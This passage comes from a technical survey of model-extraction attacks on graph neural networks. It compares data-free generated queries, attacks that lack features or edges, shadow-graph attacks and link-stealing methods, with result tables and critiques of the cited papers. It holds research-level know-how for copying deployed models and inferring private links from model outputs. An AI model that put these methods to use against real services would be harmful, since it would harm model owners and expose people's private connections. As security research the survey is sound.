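Zhuang and colleagues also ran the attack with an untrained generator, which provides the most direct published comparison between random graphs and graphs shaped by feedback. The table shows the fidelity of GCN surrogates to GCN victims that accept new graphs. Computers is a network of products that Amazon customers buy together, and OGB-Arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes. The trained generator is Type III with adjustable edges.

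| Dataset | Untrained generator | Trained generator | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.8% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| PubMed | 76.5% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| Computers | 63.9% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 68.6% | 80.8% | 85.9% |

Zhuang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GAT and GraphSAGE victims. Over all 12 combinations, the trained generator's advantage ranged from 8 to 32 percentage points and averaged 17. The trained generator also did better in link prediction, where the model predicts whether two nodes are joined. For a GCN trained on Cora, the surrogate's accuracy was 90.7 percent with the trained generator and 80.1 percent without it.

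Random graphs were clearly worse but still useful. The 81.8 percent on Cora is about three times as high as the 27.3 percent in Song and colleagues' experiment. It is also about as high as the best results from DeFazio and Ramesh, whose attacker had real word frequencies. However, the experiments used different victims, test nodes and query budgets. Zhuang and colleagues used at least 25,000 generated nodes, while Song and colleagues used 135. Using many varied random graphs may make up for much of what each one lacks.

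Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gap to how greatly untrained graphs differ from the victim's training data. They may be right, but nothing in the generator's training rewards resemblance to real data. The generator improves by finding graphs that the surrogate gets wrong, and these could look nothing like a citation network. Zhuang and colleagues do not measure whether training made their graphs more realistic, so their results cannot show whether the gap is due to realism or informativeness.

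It is also uncertain how much of the gap comes from training. Zhuang and colleagues do not say which rule the untrained generator used to create edges, and an unsuitable rule could have lowered its score. Their settings imply that training changed the generator very little. They used Adam, a training method that typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and 200 steps, a typical weight would move by at most about 0.0002. Small changes to many weights can add up, so training may still have had an effect, but gains of 17 points are surprising. A rerun with the same edges for both generators would help show how much training contributes.

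### What the generated edges contribute

Graphs without edges should make good queries against a GCN, and Zhuang and colleagues' results on Cora support this. With Type I training, these graphs gave 93.6 percent fidelity, compared with 93.8 percent for graphs that joined similar nodes.

On the Computers dataset, the results also fit the argument that edgeless queries reveal less about a GAT or GraphSAGE model than about a GCN. Joining similar nodes raised fidelity from 73.5 to 81.2 percent against GAT and from 76.4 to 83.3 percent against GraphSAGE, but only from 80.7 to 82.6 percent against the GCN. The other datasets do not follow this pattern. On PubMed, edges helped most against the GCN, raising fidelity from 89.6 to 95.8 percent, and on OGB-Arxiv they made the surrogate worse against all three victims. The surrogate was always a GCN, so it could not have copied a victim's neighbour weights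 or attention scores exactly.

When Zhuang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold on Cora and Computers, the graphs became denser and the surrogate's accuracy fell, as the averaging argument predicts. A rough calculation shows how sensitive the number of edges is to the threshold. If the feature vectors were independent noise centred on zero, with Cora's 1,433 features, the similarity of two nodes would have a standard deviation of about 0.026. A 250-node graph has 31,125 pairs of nodes, so a threshold of 0.1 would produce about two edges and a threshold of 0.005 about 13,000.

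They also report that accuracy drops sharply above a threshold of 0.11 because almost no edges remain. This is hard to reconcile with the success of their graphs that had no edges, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

Real data added surprisingly little once the attacker had a trained generator. Zhuang and colleagues gave the Type III attack either the real edges or the real features and generated the other half. On Cora, the surrogate's accuracy was 80.5 percent with real edges and 81.0 percent with real features, compared with 81.3 percent for fully generated graphs against the GCN. Real data helped more on Computers, where accuracy was 74.5 percent with real edges and 72.4 percent with real features, compared with 70.2 percent for fully generated graphs. Zhuang and colleagues do not say which victim model they used in the tests with real data, so differences of a point or less mean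 little.

### The cost in queries

Data-free attacks have a reputation for needing many queries. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports that Zhuang and colleagues' attack uses 100 queries of 250 nodes each, or 25,000 nodes. This count matches the settings they report, but it may be too low.

In the algorithm, one "query" is a full round of training with two generator steps and five surrogate steps, and each step begins by generating a graph. If all seven graphs were new and the victim had to label each one, a Type II attack would use 700 graphs, or 175,000 nodes. Type I would need more, because estimating the gradient takes additional queries to the victim. The algorithm does not specify when to draw new random numbers, so some of these graphs may be repeats that need no new labels.

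Even 25,000 nodes is about ten times the number in the version of Cora they used, so an attacker who had the real graph could query every node once with about a tenth as many queries. Zhuang and colleagues describe the accuracy with 50-node generated graphs as satisfactory, and using graphs of that size would reduce the 25,000 nodes to 5,000.

A large number of unusual queries may also attract attention. Song and colleagues argue that defences that monitor queries can easily detect generated graphs, but they tested such a defence only against their own attack, which uses real nodes.

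### Whether the result holds up elsewhere

Song and colleagues report that the data-free attack "suffers from prediction collapse", and they ran it on pieces of the real graph instead. Their settings may partly explain the collapse. They capped queries at 5 percent of the number of nodes in the dataset, and their standard model had 16 hidden units. Zhuang and colleagues used surrogates with 256 hidden units and found that 16 gave much worse results.

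The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues is more favourable to data-free attacks. However, its three versions of the attack differ in how the surrogate learns from the victim's answers, so they do not correspond to the original Types I to III, which differ in how the attacker trains the generator.

In their September 2026 review of earlier work, Song and colleagues name only one data-free attack on GNNs, which Zhuang and colleagues published in 2024. The evidence that invented graphs can work about as well as real ones for querying node classifiers therefore comes largely from that method and adaptations of it.

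## Experiments that vary knowledge of the target's node features and edges

Wu and colleagues, in work first released in 2020 and published in 2022, started from the real graph, removed either the features or the edges, and measured how much worse the copy became. Attacks with generated graphs, by contrast, start from little or no real data. In *Towards Extracting Graph Neural Network Models via Prediction Queries (Student Abstract)*, Wu, Pan and Yuan (2021) reported an attack that combined queries with the edges around the queried nodes. Its surrogate agreed with the victim on more than 80 percent of predictions.

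Wu and colleagues number their attacks from 0 to 6, according to what the attacker knows.

| Attack | Node features | Edges | Shadow graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | Of the queried nodes | Around the queried nodes | No |
| Attack-1 | Of the queried nodes | None | No |
| Attack-2 | None | The whole graph | No |
| Attack-3 | None | None | Yes |
| Attack-4 | Of the queried nodes | Around the queried nodes | Yes |
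| Attack-5 | Of the queried nodes | None | Yes |
| Attack-6 | None | The whole graph | Yes |

They leave out the attacker who knows nothing because an attacker with only labels has no inputs to pair them with. This reasoning makes sense for a transductive service, where an attacker who asks about node 412 and receives the answer "genetics" has no words or citations to train a surrogate on. It does not hold for a service that accepts uploaded graphs, because the attacker writes the inputs and therefore knows them. Zhuang and colleagues' data-free attack works in that setting.

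### The set-up for Attacks 0 to 2

Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units on each of the three citation networks, using labels for 140 papers in Cora, 120 in CiteSeer and 60 in PubMed. The surrogate was also a two-layer GCN. The attacker received only hard labels and queried about a quarter of the nodes, picked at random.

A quarter of the papers is about 680 in Cora, 830 in CiteSeer and 4,900 in PubMed, so the attacker collected far more labels than the owner had used, roughly 5 to 80 times as many. The owner's labels were correct, but the attacker's came from the victim, which misclassified 18 to 29 percent of the test papers.

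The victim always answered from its own complete records, which gave the attacker a considerable advantage because gaps in the attacker's knowledge could harm only the surrogate's training graph. Song and colleagues studied a victim that sees only the queried nodes and the edges among them, and found its answers substantially less accurate than those based on the full graph. With neighbours up to two links away, the answers were occasionally worse than for nodes with no edges.

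The results of Attacks 0 to 2 therefore show how much features and edges help train the surrogate, but not what would happen if the attacker queried the victim with made-up features and edges.

### Attack-0: inventing the words of neighbouring papers

In Attack-0, the attacker knows the queried papers' words and the citations up to two links away from them, but not the words of the unqueried papers along those links. If the attacker queries a quarter of the papers at random, it doesn't know the words of about three in four of a queried paper's neighbours.

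Wu and colleagues fill it by assuming that linked papers have similar words. For a paper u with unknown words, they compute

x′ᵤ = α · (1/n) · Σ xⱼ/Dⱼ + (1 − α) · (1/m) · Σ xₖ/Dₖ

The first sum runs over the n queried papers one link away from u, and the second over the m queried papers two links away. D is the number of links a paper has, so a paper with many links contributes less. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the direct neighbours get.

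Take the vocabulary "neuron", "gene" and "proof" again, and suppose that u has two queried neighbours. One has the features (1, 1, 0) and two links, and the other has (1, 0, 0) and four links. A third queried paper, two links away from u, has the features (0, 1, 1) and two links. The calculation with α = 0.8 is:

- Direct neighbours: ½ × [(0.5, 0.5, 0) + (0.25, 0, 0)] = (0.375, 0.25, 0)
- Paper two links away: (0, 0.5, 0.5)
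- Result: 0.8 × (0.375, 0.25, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.3, 0.3, 0.1)

The invented paper is mostly about neurons and genes, with a small weight on "proof". Wu and colleagues' pseudocode seems to divide by D twice, which would give (0.125, 0.15, 0.05) instead, so it is unclear which version produced their results.

The invented papers have no labels because the victim never classified them, and they serve only as neighbours for the queried papers while the surrogate trains.

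Inventing features for neighbouring papers raised the surrogate's fidelity slightly. The table shows its fidelity with no invented features, with invented features for direct neighbours, and with invented features for papers up to two links away.

| Dataset | No invented neighbours | One link away | Up to two links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.9% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| CiteSeer | 81.6% | 84.8% | 83.4% |
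| PubMed | 87.9% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The gains from direct neighbours were between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points. On CiteSeer and PubMed, they were about as large as the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points without the invented neighbours. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on every dataset.

Extending to papers two links away gave slightly worse results, probably because the attacker knows less about those papers. A paper two links from the nearest queried paper has no queried neighbours, so the first sum in the formula is empty. The choice of α usually changed the results by less than 5 points. Higher values worked better on Cora and CiteSeer, but PubMed showed no clear pattern.

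I find the first column of the table more striking than the gains. Without invented neighbours, the surrogate still matched the victim on 86.9 percent of test papers, even though its training graph presumably contained only the queried papers and the citations among them. If a quarter of the papers are queried, both ends of a citation are queried only one time in sixteen. That leaves about 330 of Cora's 5,278 citations, or about one link per paper instead of 3.9. Real words and good answers from the victim seem to make up for the missing edges.

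### Attack-1: learning a plausible set of edges

In Attack-1, the attacker has the words of the queried papers but not their citations. Wu and colleagues fill in the edges with LDS, a method developed in *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues, 2019) for ordinary classification tasks where the graph is incomplete or missing.

LDS gives every pair of nodes a probability of being linked. It starts by linking each node to the 10 or 20 others with the most similar features, and sets those probabilities to one and all others to zero. It then alternates between two steps:

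1. Draw graphs from the probabilities and train a GCN on them, using some of the labelled nodes.
2. Measure the GCN's error on other labelled nodes, and adjust the link probabilities to reduce it.

Edges cannot change gradually, so in the second step Franceschi and colleagues treat each drawn edge as if it were its probability. This gives an approximate direction for the adjustment. They classify a node by averaging the GCN's predictions over 16 drawn graphs.

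LDS was tested on Cora and CiteSeer with all citations removed. The networks learned from true labels rather than a victim model's outputs, but the results show how useful different kinds of made-up edges are when the features are real.

| Edges | Accuracy on Cora | Accuracy on CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 56.7% |
| Sparse random graph | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Dense graph, all edges equally likely | 59.1% | 58.4% |
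| Links between papers with similar words | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| Learned with LDS | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Sparse random edges were much worse than no edges, as one would expect if they mix information from unrelated papers. The dense graph did no harm, which is more surprising because averaging should make its nodes look alike. Franceschi and colleagues do not explain why this did not hurt their network's performance.

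An attacker can benefit from learned edges even when they are not in the real graph. On Cora, LDS gave links within a class, on average, 10 to 100 times the probability of other links. Franceschi and colleagues conclude that favouring links within a class seems to matter more on these datasets than finding the exact links.

The number of probabilities LDS must learn grows with the square of the number of nodes, from about 230,000 for 680 Cora papers to 12 million for 4,900 PubMed papers. Franceschi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet handle large datasets. Wu and colleagues also suggest setting the density of the learned graph close to the target's, which requires knowing roughly how many links the target has.

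### Attack-2: replacing features with an identity number

The attacker in Attack-2 knows every citation in the network but none of the papers' words. Wu and colleagues give each node a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the node's own position and zeros elsewhere. In a graph of three papers, the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The researchers rejected arbitrary features because these might not resemble the real ones. They also thought it would be too hard to reconstruct the real words from labels and edges, since that would mean learning the victim model's task in reverse before copying the model.

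The one-hot vectors together form the identity matrix, so the first step of the GCN simplifies from Â · X · W₀ to Â · W₀. Each row of W₀ now corresponds to one paper instead of one word. In the earlier example of three papers in a chain, the surrogate represents paper 1 as half of its own row plus 0.41 times the row of paper 2. Papers with many neighbours in common get similar representations and tend to receive the same class.

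This works only to the extent that citations reveal a paper's class. The surrogate also has more weights to learn on a large graph. Its W₀ has 43,328 weights for Cora and 315,472 for PubMed, compared with 22,928 and 8,000 in the victims' W₀.

The surrogate can label only papers in the known graph, because a new paper has no row in W₀. To label one, the attacker would have to add a row and train again. Even a perfect copy would therefore not work on another network. The surrogates from Attacks 0 and 1 have weights for words rather than individual papers, so they could in principle run on any graph with the same vocabulary.

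### What missing features and missing edges cost

The table gives the main results. Wu and colleagues used the feature-only network, an ordinary neural network that ignores edges, as a baseline.

| Attacker or model | Cora fidelity | CiteSeer fidelity | PubMed fidelity | Cora accuracy | CiteSeer accuracy | PubMed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0: features and nearby edges | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 79.9% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
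| Attack-1: features only | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Attack-2: edges only | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Feature-only network | 59.0% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 57.7% | 59.6% | 72.7% |
| Victim | – | – | – | 81.6% | 71.3% | 80.0% |

Without edges, the attacker's fidelity was lower than Attack-0's by 7.1 points on Cora, 9.4 on CiteSeer and 3.3 on PubMed. Without features, it was lower by 8.7, 24.6 and 16.2 points. Missing features reduced fidelity more than missing edges on all three graphs, though only slightly more on Cora. This held even though the attacker without features had the whole citation network, while the attacker without edges had the words of only a quarter of the papers.

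These losses depend on how well each attack replaces the missing information. LDS tunes its edges to the classification task, while a one-hot vector contains no information about a paper's content. Wu and colleagues expect Attack-2 to improve if the attacker can learn enough about the features to create realistic ones. Some of the difference between 9.4 and 24.6 points on CiteSeer may therefore come from the replacements used.

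The small drop on PubMed without edges fits Kipf and Welling's finding that a network using words alone does fairly well there, since a victim that relies less on citations is easier to copy without them.

Edges alone gave lower fidelity than the feature-only network on CiteSeer and PubMed, but almost 22 points higher fidelity on Cora. The 3.3-point gap on PubMed is weak evidence because Attack-2's results there had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

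The baseline may be too weak. Wu and colleagues do not say which labels they used to train it, but its accuracy on Cora and PubMed is within three points of that of Kipf and Welling's feature-only network, which was trained on 20 true labels per class. If the baseline had equally few labels, it had far fewer than the attacks. A feature-only network trained on all the victim's outputs would probably do better, which would make Attack-2 look worse and reduce the apparent benefit of LDS in Attack-1.

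Attack-1 was more accurate than Attack-0 on CiteSeer and PubMed but had lower fidelity. LDS searches for edges that help with classification, which may let the surrogate correct some of the victim's mistakes. On these two datasets, an attacker who only wants a working classifier therefore does not need the missing edges, though one who wants to reproduce the victim's errors still would.

More queries helped all three attacks. When Wu and colleagues raised the share of queried nodes from 5 to 25 percent in Attack-0, accuracy rose from 59.9 to 67.0 percent on CiteSeer, but only from about 70 to 73 percent on PubMed. Five percent of PubMed is already almost 1,000 papers, compared with 166 for CiteSeer.

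The fidelity figures could be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues drew the queried papers from the whole graph and do not say whether they excluded the 1,000 test papers. If they did not, the surrogate would have trained on about 250 of them. If it matched the victim's predictions on all of these, Attack-0's 89.6 percent on Cora would correspond to about 86 percent on the remaining test papers.

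All three ways of filling gaps also rely on linked papers being alike, so they could make the surrogate less accurate on a graph such as RomanEmpire, where most linked nodes differ in class. Wu and colleagues tested only GCNs on small citation networks, with the same architecture for victim and surrogate, so their finding that features matter more than edges may not hold elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues reran the attacks on more graphs and found much smaller losses when the attacker lacked knowledge of either features or edges.

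### How an attacker might learn features or edges

Edges are often easier to obtain than features, because either person in a friendship can reveal it. Wu and colleagues mention that an attacker could collect public links to get the complete graph that Attack-2 needs. Leaked profiles can give an attacker features without edges.

A victim model's outputs can also reveal edges. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that a GNN tends to give linked nodes similar class probabilities, because each node's features contribute to the other's prediction. An attacker can compare the probabilities for two nodes and treat a close match as a sign of a link.

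AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair of nodes looks more alike than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing gives 0.5. With the victim's outputs alone, the best AUC was 0.959 on CiteSeer but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. Knowing some of the real links helped most, and an attacker with half of them reached 0.973 on CiteSeer, 0.954 on Cora and 0.947 on PubMed.

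An attacker may be unable to reconstruct the graph even with an AUC of 0.959, because He et al. tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, while almost all pairs in a real network are unlinked. One version of their attack on CiteSeer found 99.1 percent of the links, and 78.8 percent of the pairs it marked as linked were correct. These figures imply that it also marked about 27 percent of the unlinked pairs as linked. Applied to all 5.5 million pairs in CiteSeer, the same cut-off would produce about 1.5 million false links alongside 4,600 real ones.

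A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false links, and those that remain might still help steal a model. Papers with similar class probabilities usually belong to the same predicted class, and the results with LDS suggest that links within a class help even when they aren't real. He and colleagues did not test this because their goal was to find the links themselves.

The method needs class probabilities, but Wu and colleagues' attacker receives only hard labels, which reveal much less about which papers are linked. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, more than 500,000 pairs of papers would share a class, and only about 4,300 of those pairs would be linked. Hiding some of the probabilities gives little protection. When the victim returned only the two highest, the AUC on CiteSeer for an attacker who knew half of the links fell from 0.973 to 0.958.

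Later studies tested link stealing against other kinds of victim and with different attacker knowledge. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that class probabilities also reveal links when the victim accepts new graphs, even if the attacker knows nothing about the graph's structure. *LinkThief* (Zhang, 2024) used some leaked edges and a shadow graph to find more of the links between nodes with dissimilar outputs, which earlier attacks miss. *DM4Steal* (2024) reports successful attacks under six combinations of features, partial edges and shadow data, including attacks on GNNs with defences.

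Inferred links would be most useful in Attack-1, where the attacker has the queried papers' words and could add likely links among them. They would help little in Attack-2, because to infer the whole graph from outputs, the attacker would need the victim model's output for every node, and would then already have every label that the Attack-2 surrogate could provide.

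## Experiments with shadow graphs

A shadow graph gives the attacker real features and real edges that belong together, but not the ones the victim was trained on. If the attacker also has the shadow graph's true labels, it can train a classifier on them without querying the victim. If the victim accepts uploaded graphs, the attacker can instead submit the shadow graph as realistic queries and train on the responses. Wu and colleagues relied mainly on true labels in their Attacks 3 to 6, while Shen and colleagues relied mainly on queries, though their attacker also needs true labels.

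### Cutting one citation network in two

Wu and colleagues made their shadow graphs by dividing Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They first looked for communities, meaning groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite the rest, with a method that Clauset, Newman and Moore published in 2004. The method tries to maximise a score called modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (k/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of edges inside a community, k is the number of edge ends at its nodes, and m is the number of edges in the whole network. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the community, and the second is the share expected if the same nodes were joined at random.

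Two triangles joined by one extra edge form a graph with seven edges. If each triangle is its own community, L is 3 and k is 7 for each, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all six nodes are in one community, Q is zero. The method starts with each node in its own community and repeatedly merges the two communities whose merger raises Q the most.

The researchers then gave some communities to the victim and the others to the attacker. In Cora, the victim's graph had 1,408 papers and the shadow graph had 1,300. In CiteSeer, the victim's graph had 1,320 papers, about 40 percent of the total. For PubMed they also report 1,408 papers and call this about 50 percent, but it is 7 percent of PubMed's 19,717 papers. The number may have been copied from Cora by mistake, so the size of the PubMed shadow graph is uncertain.

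This split makes the two graphs somewhat different. Linked papers usually share a field, so the papers in a community probably come mostly from a few fields, and the victim's half may have a different mix of fields from the attacker's. A random split would make the halves more alike.

### A classifier that never asks the victim anything

In Attack-3, the attacker has only the shadow graph and labels for some of its papers, and trains a two-layer GCN as the surrogate on these labels. The GCN can also run on the victim's graph because both graphs use the same vocabulary.

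The attacker in Attacks 4 to 6 also knows something about the victim's graph, as in Attacks 0 to 2. The attacker gets query responses for roughly 10 percent of the graph's nodes, compared with 25 percent in the earlier attacks.

| Attacker or model | Cora fidelity | CiteSeer fidelity | PubMed fidelity | Cora accuracy | CiteSeer accuracy | PubMed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-3: shadow graph only | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
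| Attack-4: plus features and nearby edges | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Attack-5: plus features | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 69.9% | 79.9% |
| Attack-6: plus all edges | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 64.9% | 73.7% |
| Victim | – | – | – | 81.6% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Attack-3's surrogate was within one percentage point of the victim's accuracy on all three datasets. Its fidelity was only 71 to 82 percent because it was trained without examples of the victim's mistakes, which makes it more a competing model than a copy. Shen and colleagues similarly object that an attacker cannot realistically expect to imitate a model without interacting with it.

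Two competing classifiers would agree fairly often even if neither copied the other. On Cora, the victim classified 81.6 percent of test papers correctly and the surrogate 80.9 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 66 percent and they would occasionally choose the same wrong field, so they would agree on about 67 percent. They actually agreed on 79 percent, presumably because some papers are hard for any classifier. This is a useful baseline for stealing attacks in general, since part of any surrogate's fidelity comes from both models being right about the same easy nodes.

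A larger shadow graph made the surrogate more accurate, but its fidelity soon levelled off. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the victim being transductive, which they think makes an equivalent copy hard to obtain. A simpler explanation is that more true labels help the surrogate predict the research fields but carry no information about this victim's errors. If so, fidelity should plateau at the same level with an inductive victim.

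### Adding queries to the shadow graph

Attack-4 combines the shadow graph with the training graph from Attack-0. Wu and colleagues left the two graphs unconnected because they feared that invented links between them would do harm. The surrogate trains on both at once, using true labels for the shadow graph and the victim model's outputs for the Attack-0 graph.

The victim's answers added little. Attack-4's fidelity was 2.2 points higher than Attack-3's on CiteSeer, 1.9 points higher on PubMed and the same on Cora, where its accuracy was slightly lower. Attack-5, which uses edges learned with LDS instead of real ones, improved on Attack-3's fidelity by 1.7 points on Cora and 1.3 on CiteSeer, but not on PubMed. On Cora it had higher fidelity than Attack-4, though it uses less knowledge. Such small differences are weak evidence of which extra knowledge is better.

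Querying more nodes barely helped either. The researchers point out that the shadow graph usually contains more papers than the queried papers and their neighbours combined. Ten percent of the victim's Cora graph is about 140 papers, while the shadow graph has 1,300.

Training on the true labels may even reduce fidelity. Attack-0, with no shadow graph, reached 89.6 percent fidelity on Cora, while Attack-4, with more kinds of knowledge, reached only 79.0 percent. The comparison is loose, because Attack-0 had more queries and a victim trained on the full network. Still, the shadow labels don't teach the surrogate to repeat the victim's mistakes, and may teach it to correct them. An attacker who wanted fidelity could give the victim's answers more weight during training, or use the shadow papers' features and edges without their labels.

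### Helping the attacker who has only edges

An attacker with edges but no features had the worst results in the earlier experiments, and Wu and colleagues wanted to know if a shadow graph could help. The two kinds of data do not fit together directly. The surrogate from Attack-2 takes an identity number for each node, whereas the shadow graph has words. Attack-6 therefore trains separate models and combines their outputs:

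1. On the shadow graph, the attacker trains one GCN with identity numbers, as in Attack-2, and another with real words, as in Attack-3.
2. Each model gives every shadow paper a probability for each field. The attacker trains a small network to predict the true field from both sets of probabilities.
3. On the victim's graph, the attacker trains a new identity-number model with the victim's answers.
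4. The small network combines this new model's probabilities with those of the word-based model.

On CiteSeer, Attack-6 reached 73.1 percent fidelity, compared with 60.2 percent for Attack-2. On PubMed it reached 81.3 percent, compared with 72.8, although results there varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.6 points). There was no gain on Cora, where fidelity was 79.1 percent, compared with 80.9. The attacks also targeted different victim models, trained on the whole network for Attack-2 and on part of it for Attack-6.

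The comparison with Attack-3 is fairer because both attacks had the same victim, and it makes combining a shadow graph with the victim's edges look much less useful. The two attacks' fidelity differed by at most two points on every dataset, and Attack-6's surrogate was less accurate than Attack-3's by 4.3 points on CiteSeer and 6.2 points on PubMed. The shadow graph helped an attacker who had only the edges, but an attacker who already had a shadow graph gained almost nothing from the edges and would usually have done better without them.

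Wu and colleagues also do not explain how the attacker in Attack-6 runs the word-based model on papers in the victim's graph. The model requires the words of any paper it classifies, and the attacker does not know the words of those papers.

### Shadow data as queries to an inductive victim

Shen and colleagues attacked three kinds of inductive GNN (GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN) on six datasets. DBLP, PubMed and a version of CiteSeer with 4,230 papers are citation networks, and Coauthor is a network of physicists. ACM links papers that share an author, and Amazon links photography products that customers buy together.

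They split each dataset at random, using 20 percent of the nodes to train the victim, 30 percent for the attacker's queries and 50 percent for testing. On PubMed, the victim had about 3,900 papers and the attacker about 5,900. Because the split was random rather than by community, the query graph should be statistically very close to the victim's training data.

The victim returns one of three kinds of answer:

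- An embedding, which is the list of 64, 128 or 256 numbers that the model uses internally to describe a node.
- A probability for each class.
- The node's position on a two-dimensional map. A method called t-SNE draws the map from the embeddings and tries to keep similar nodes close together. Services may offer such maps to help customers visualise their data.

The surrogate consists of a GNN and a small classifier on top of it. The attacker trains the GNN to reproduce the victim's outputs, whatever their type, then freezes it and trains the classifier using the true classes of the queried nodes.

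Shen and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker already has these true classes. Their attacker holds 1.5 times as many labelled nodes as the model's owner used, and could probably match the victim's accuracy by training a GNN normally, without stealing anything. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants fidelity, but even then some of the agreement between the stolen model and the victim comes from the labels.

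The researchers compare their attack with Attack-3 on PubMed and conclude that querying the victim helps. Attack-3 had 81.8 percent fidelity, while their GraphSAGE surrogate had 90.3 percent against GIN, 89.8 percent against GAT and 92.4 percent against GraphSAGE. They did not test a surrogate trained on the same labels without queries, a comparison that would show how much the victim's answers contribute.

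It probably does, but the victims in the two experiments were too different for the comparison to measure how much. In the GIN experiment, the victim was 92.4 percent accurate and the surrogate 87.5 percent, so they had to agree on at least 79.9 percent of nodes. In Attack-3, the minimum was 60.5 percent.

### Rebuilding the edges before asking

Shen and colleagues also consider an attacker who has the query nodes' features but not their edges. The attacker needs some edges to query an inductive victim, and creates them with IDGL (Chen, Wu and Zaki, 2020).

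IDGL first links each node to the 24 others with the most similar features. A GNN computes embeddings on this graph, and IDGL draws new edges between nodes with similar embeddings. It repeats these steps, rewarding edges that help the GNN classify nodes and keep the graph's structure reasonable, for example smooth and sparse. The attacker can do all this without the victim model, and then sends the finished graph as a query.

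The table shows the fidelity of GraphSAGE surrogates to GraphSAGE victims.

| Dataset | Embeddings, real edges | Embeddings, rebuilt edges | Probabilities, real edges | Probabilities, rebuilt edges | Map positions, real edges | Map positions, rebuilt edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 90.4% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| PubMed | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
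| CiteSeer | 91.4% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Coauthor | 97.0% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| ACM | 94.1% | 94.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Amazon | 94.1% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 74.1% | 74.3% |

Averaged over the six datasets, fidelity with rebuilt edges was within one percentage point of fidelity with real edges for every kind of answer. In Attack-1, by contrast, missing edges lowered fidelity by 3 to 9 points, because the victim answered from its own real edges while the surrogate trained on invented ones. Here, the victim and the surrogate both receive the rebuilt graph, so the answers are computed from the same input the surrogate trains on.

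The real edges were also less useful than they might seem, because the attacker had only those among the query nodes. With a random 30 percent of the nodes, each node keeps about 30 percent of its neighbours. On PubMed, that leaves 1.3 links per paper instead of 4.5. Rebuilt edges sometimes did slightly better, perhaps because the rebuilt graph can have more edges and IDGL used the nodes' classes to build it.

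The surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on how the attacker rebuilds the graph. Shen and colleagues compared IDGL with two simpler ways of choosing edges, using a GAT victim that returned embeddings on CiteSeer. The surrogate reached 87.9 percent accuracy with IDGL, 73.7 percent when the attacker linked nodes with similar features, and 41.1 percent with random edges.

This is some of the clearest evidence against using random edges, because the attacker had real features, a large query budget and even the true labels. It also fits the argument from homophily. However, the random graph had 24 neighbours per node, far more than the real citation network, so heavy averaging could account for part of the loss. Testing a random graph with two or three neighbours per node would separate the effect of density from that of random edges.

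### What each kind of answer reveals

Embeddings and probabilities were about equally useful. With real edges, average fidelity in the table is 93.5 percent for embeddings and 92.3 percent for probabilities. For map positions it is 81.1 percent, and fidelity varied much more between datasets.

A map describes each node with two numbers instead of 256, so it carries less information. The surrogate's design makes this worse because its GNN has to produce an output of the same length as the victim's answer, which means the classifier on top receives only two numbers per node. On CiteSeer, the resulting surrogate was 70.0 percent accurate, compared with 91.8 percent for the victim. Someone with true labels for 30 percent of the nodes would probably have done better by ignoring the map.

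The attacker did not need to know the victim's architecture. Shen and colleagues tried all nine pairings of the three kinds of GNN on PubMed, and the surrogates were close to the victims in accuracy whenever the victims returned embeddings or probabilities. Some victims were easier to copy than others. On Amazon, with probabilities and real edges, a GraphSAGE surrogate matched a GAT victim on 93.1 percent of nodes but a GIN victim on only 77.8 percent.

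Smaller query graphs worked nearly as well. A surrogate trained on GraphSAGE embeddings reached 83.9 percent accuracy when the attacker queried 3 percent of PubMed's nodes, which is still almost 600 papers, and 87.0 percent when the attacker queried 27 percent.

Shen and colleagues found that the accuracy and fidelity of surrogates were strongly correlated, at 0.95 or higher, and suggest that an attacker who wants fidelity could aim for accuracy. That advice suits their victim models, most of which were over 90 percent accurate, so the two measures could not differ much. It would have misled the attacker in Attack-3, whose surrogate was as accurate as the victim on CiteSeer but disagreed with it on more than a quarter of the papers.

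### Getting more from each answer

Podhajski and colleagues kept this set-up and changed how the surrogate learns. They also found that the published code for the original experiments drew test nodes from the whole dataset, so some had also been used to train the victim or the surrogate. They reran the original attack with separate nodes for each purpose.

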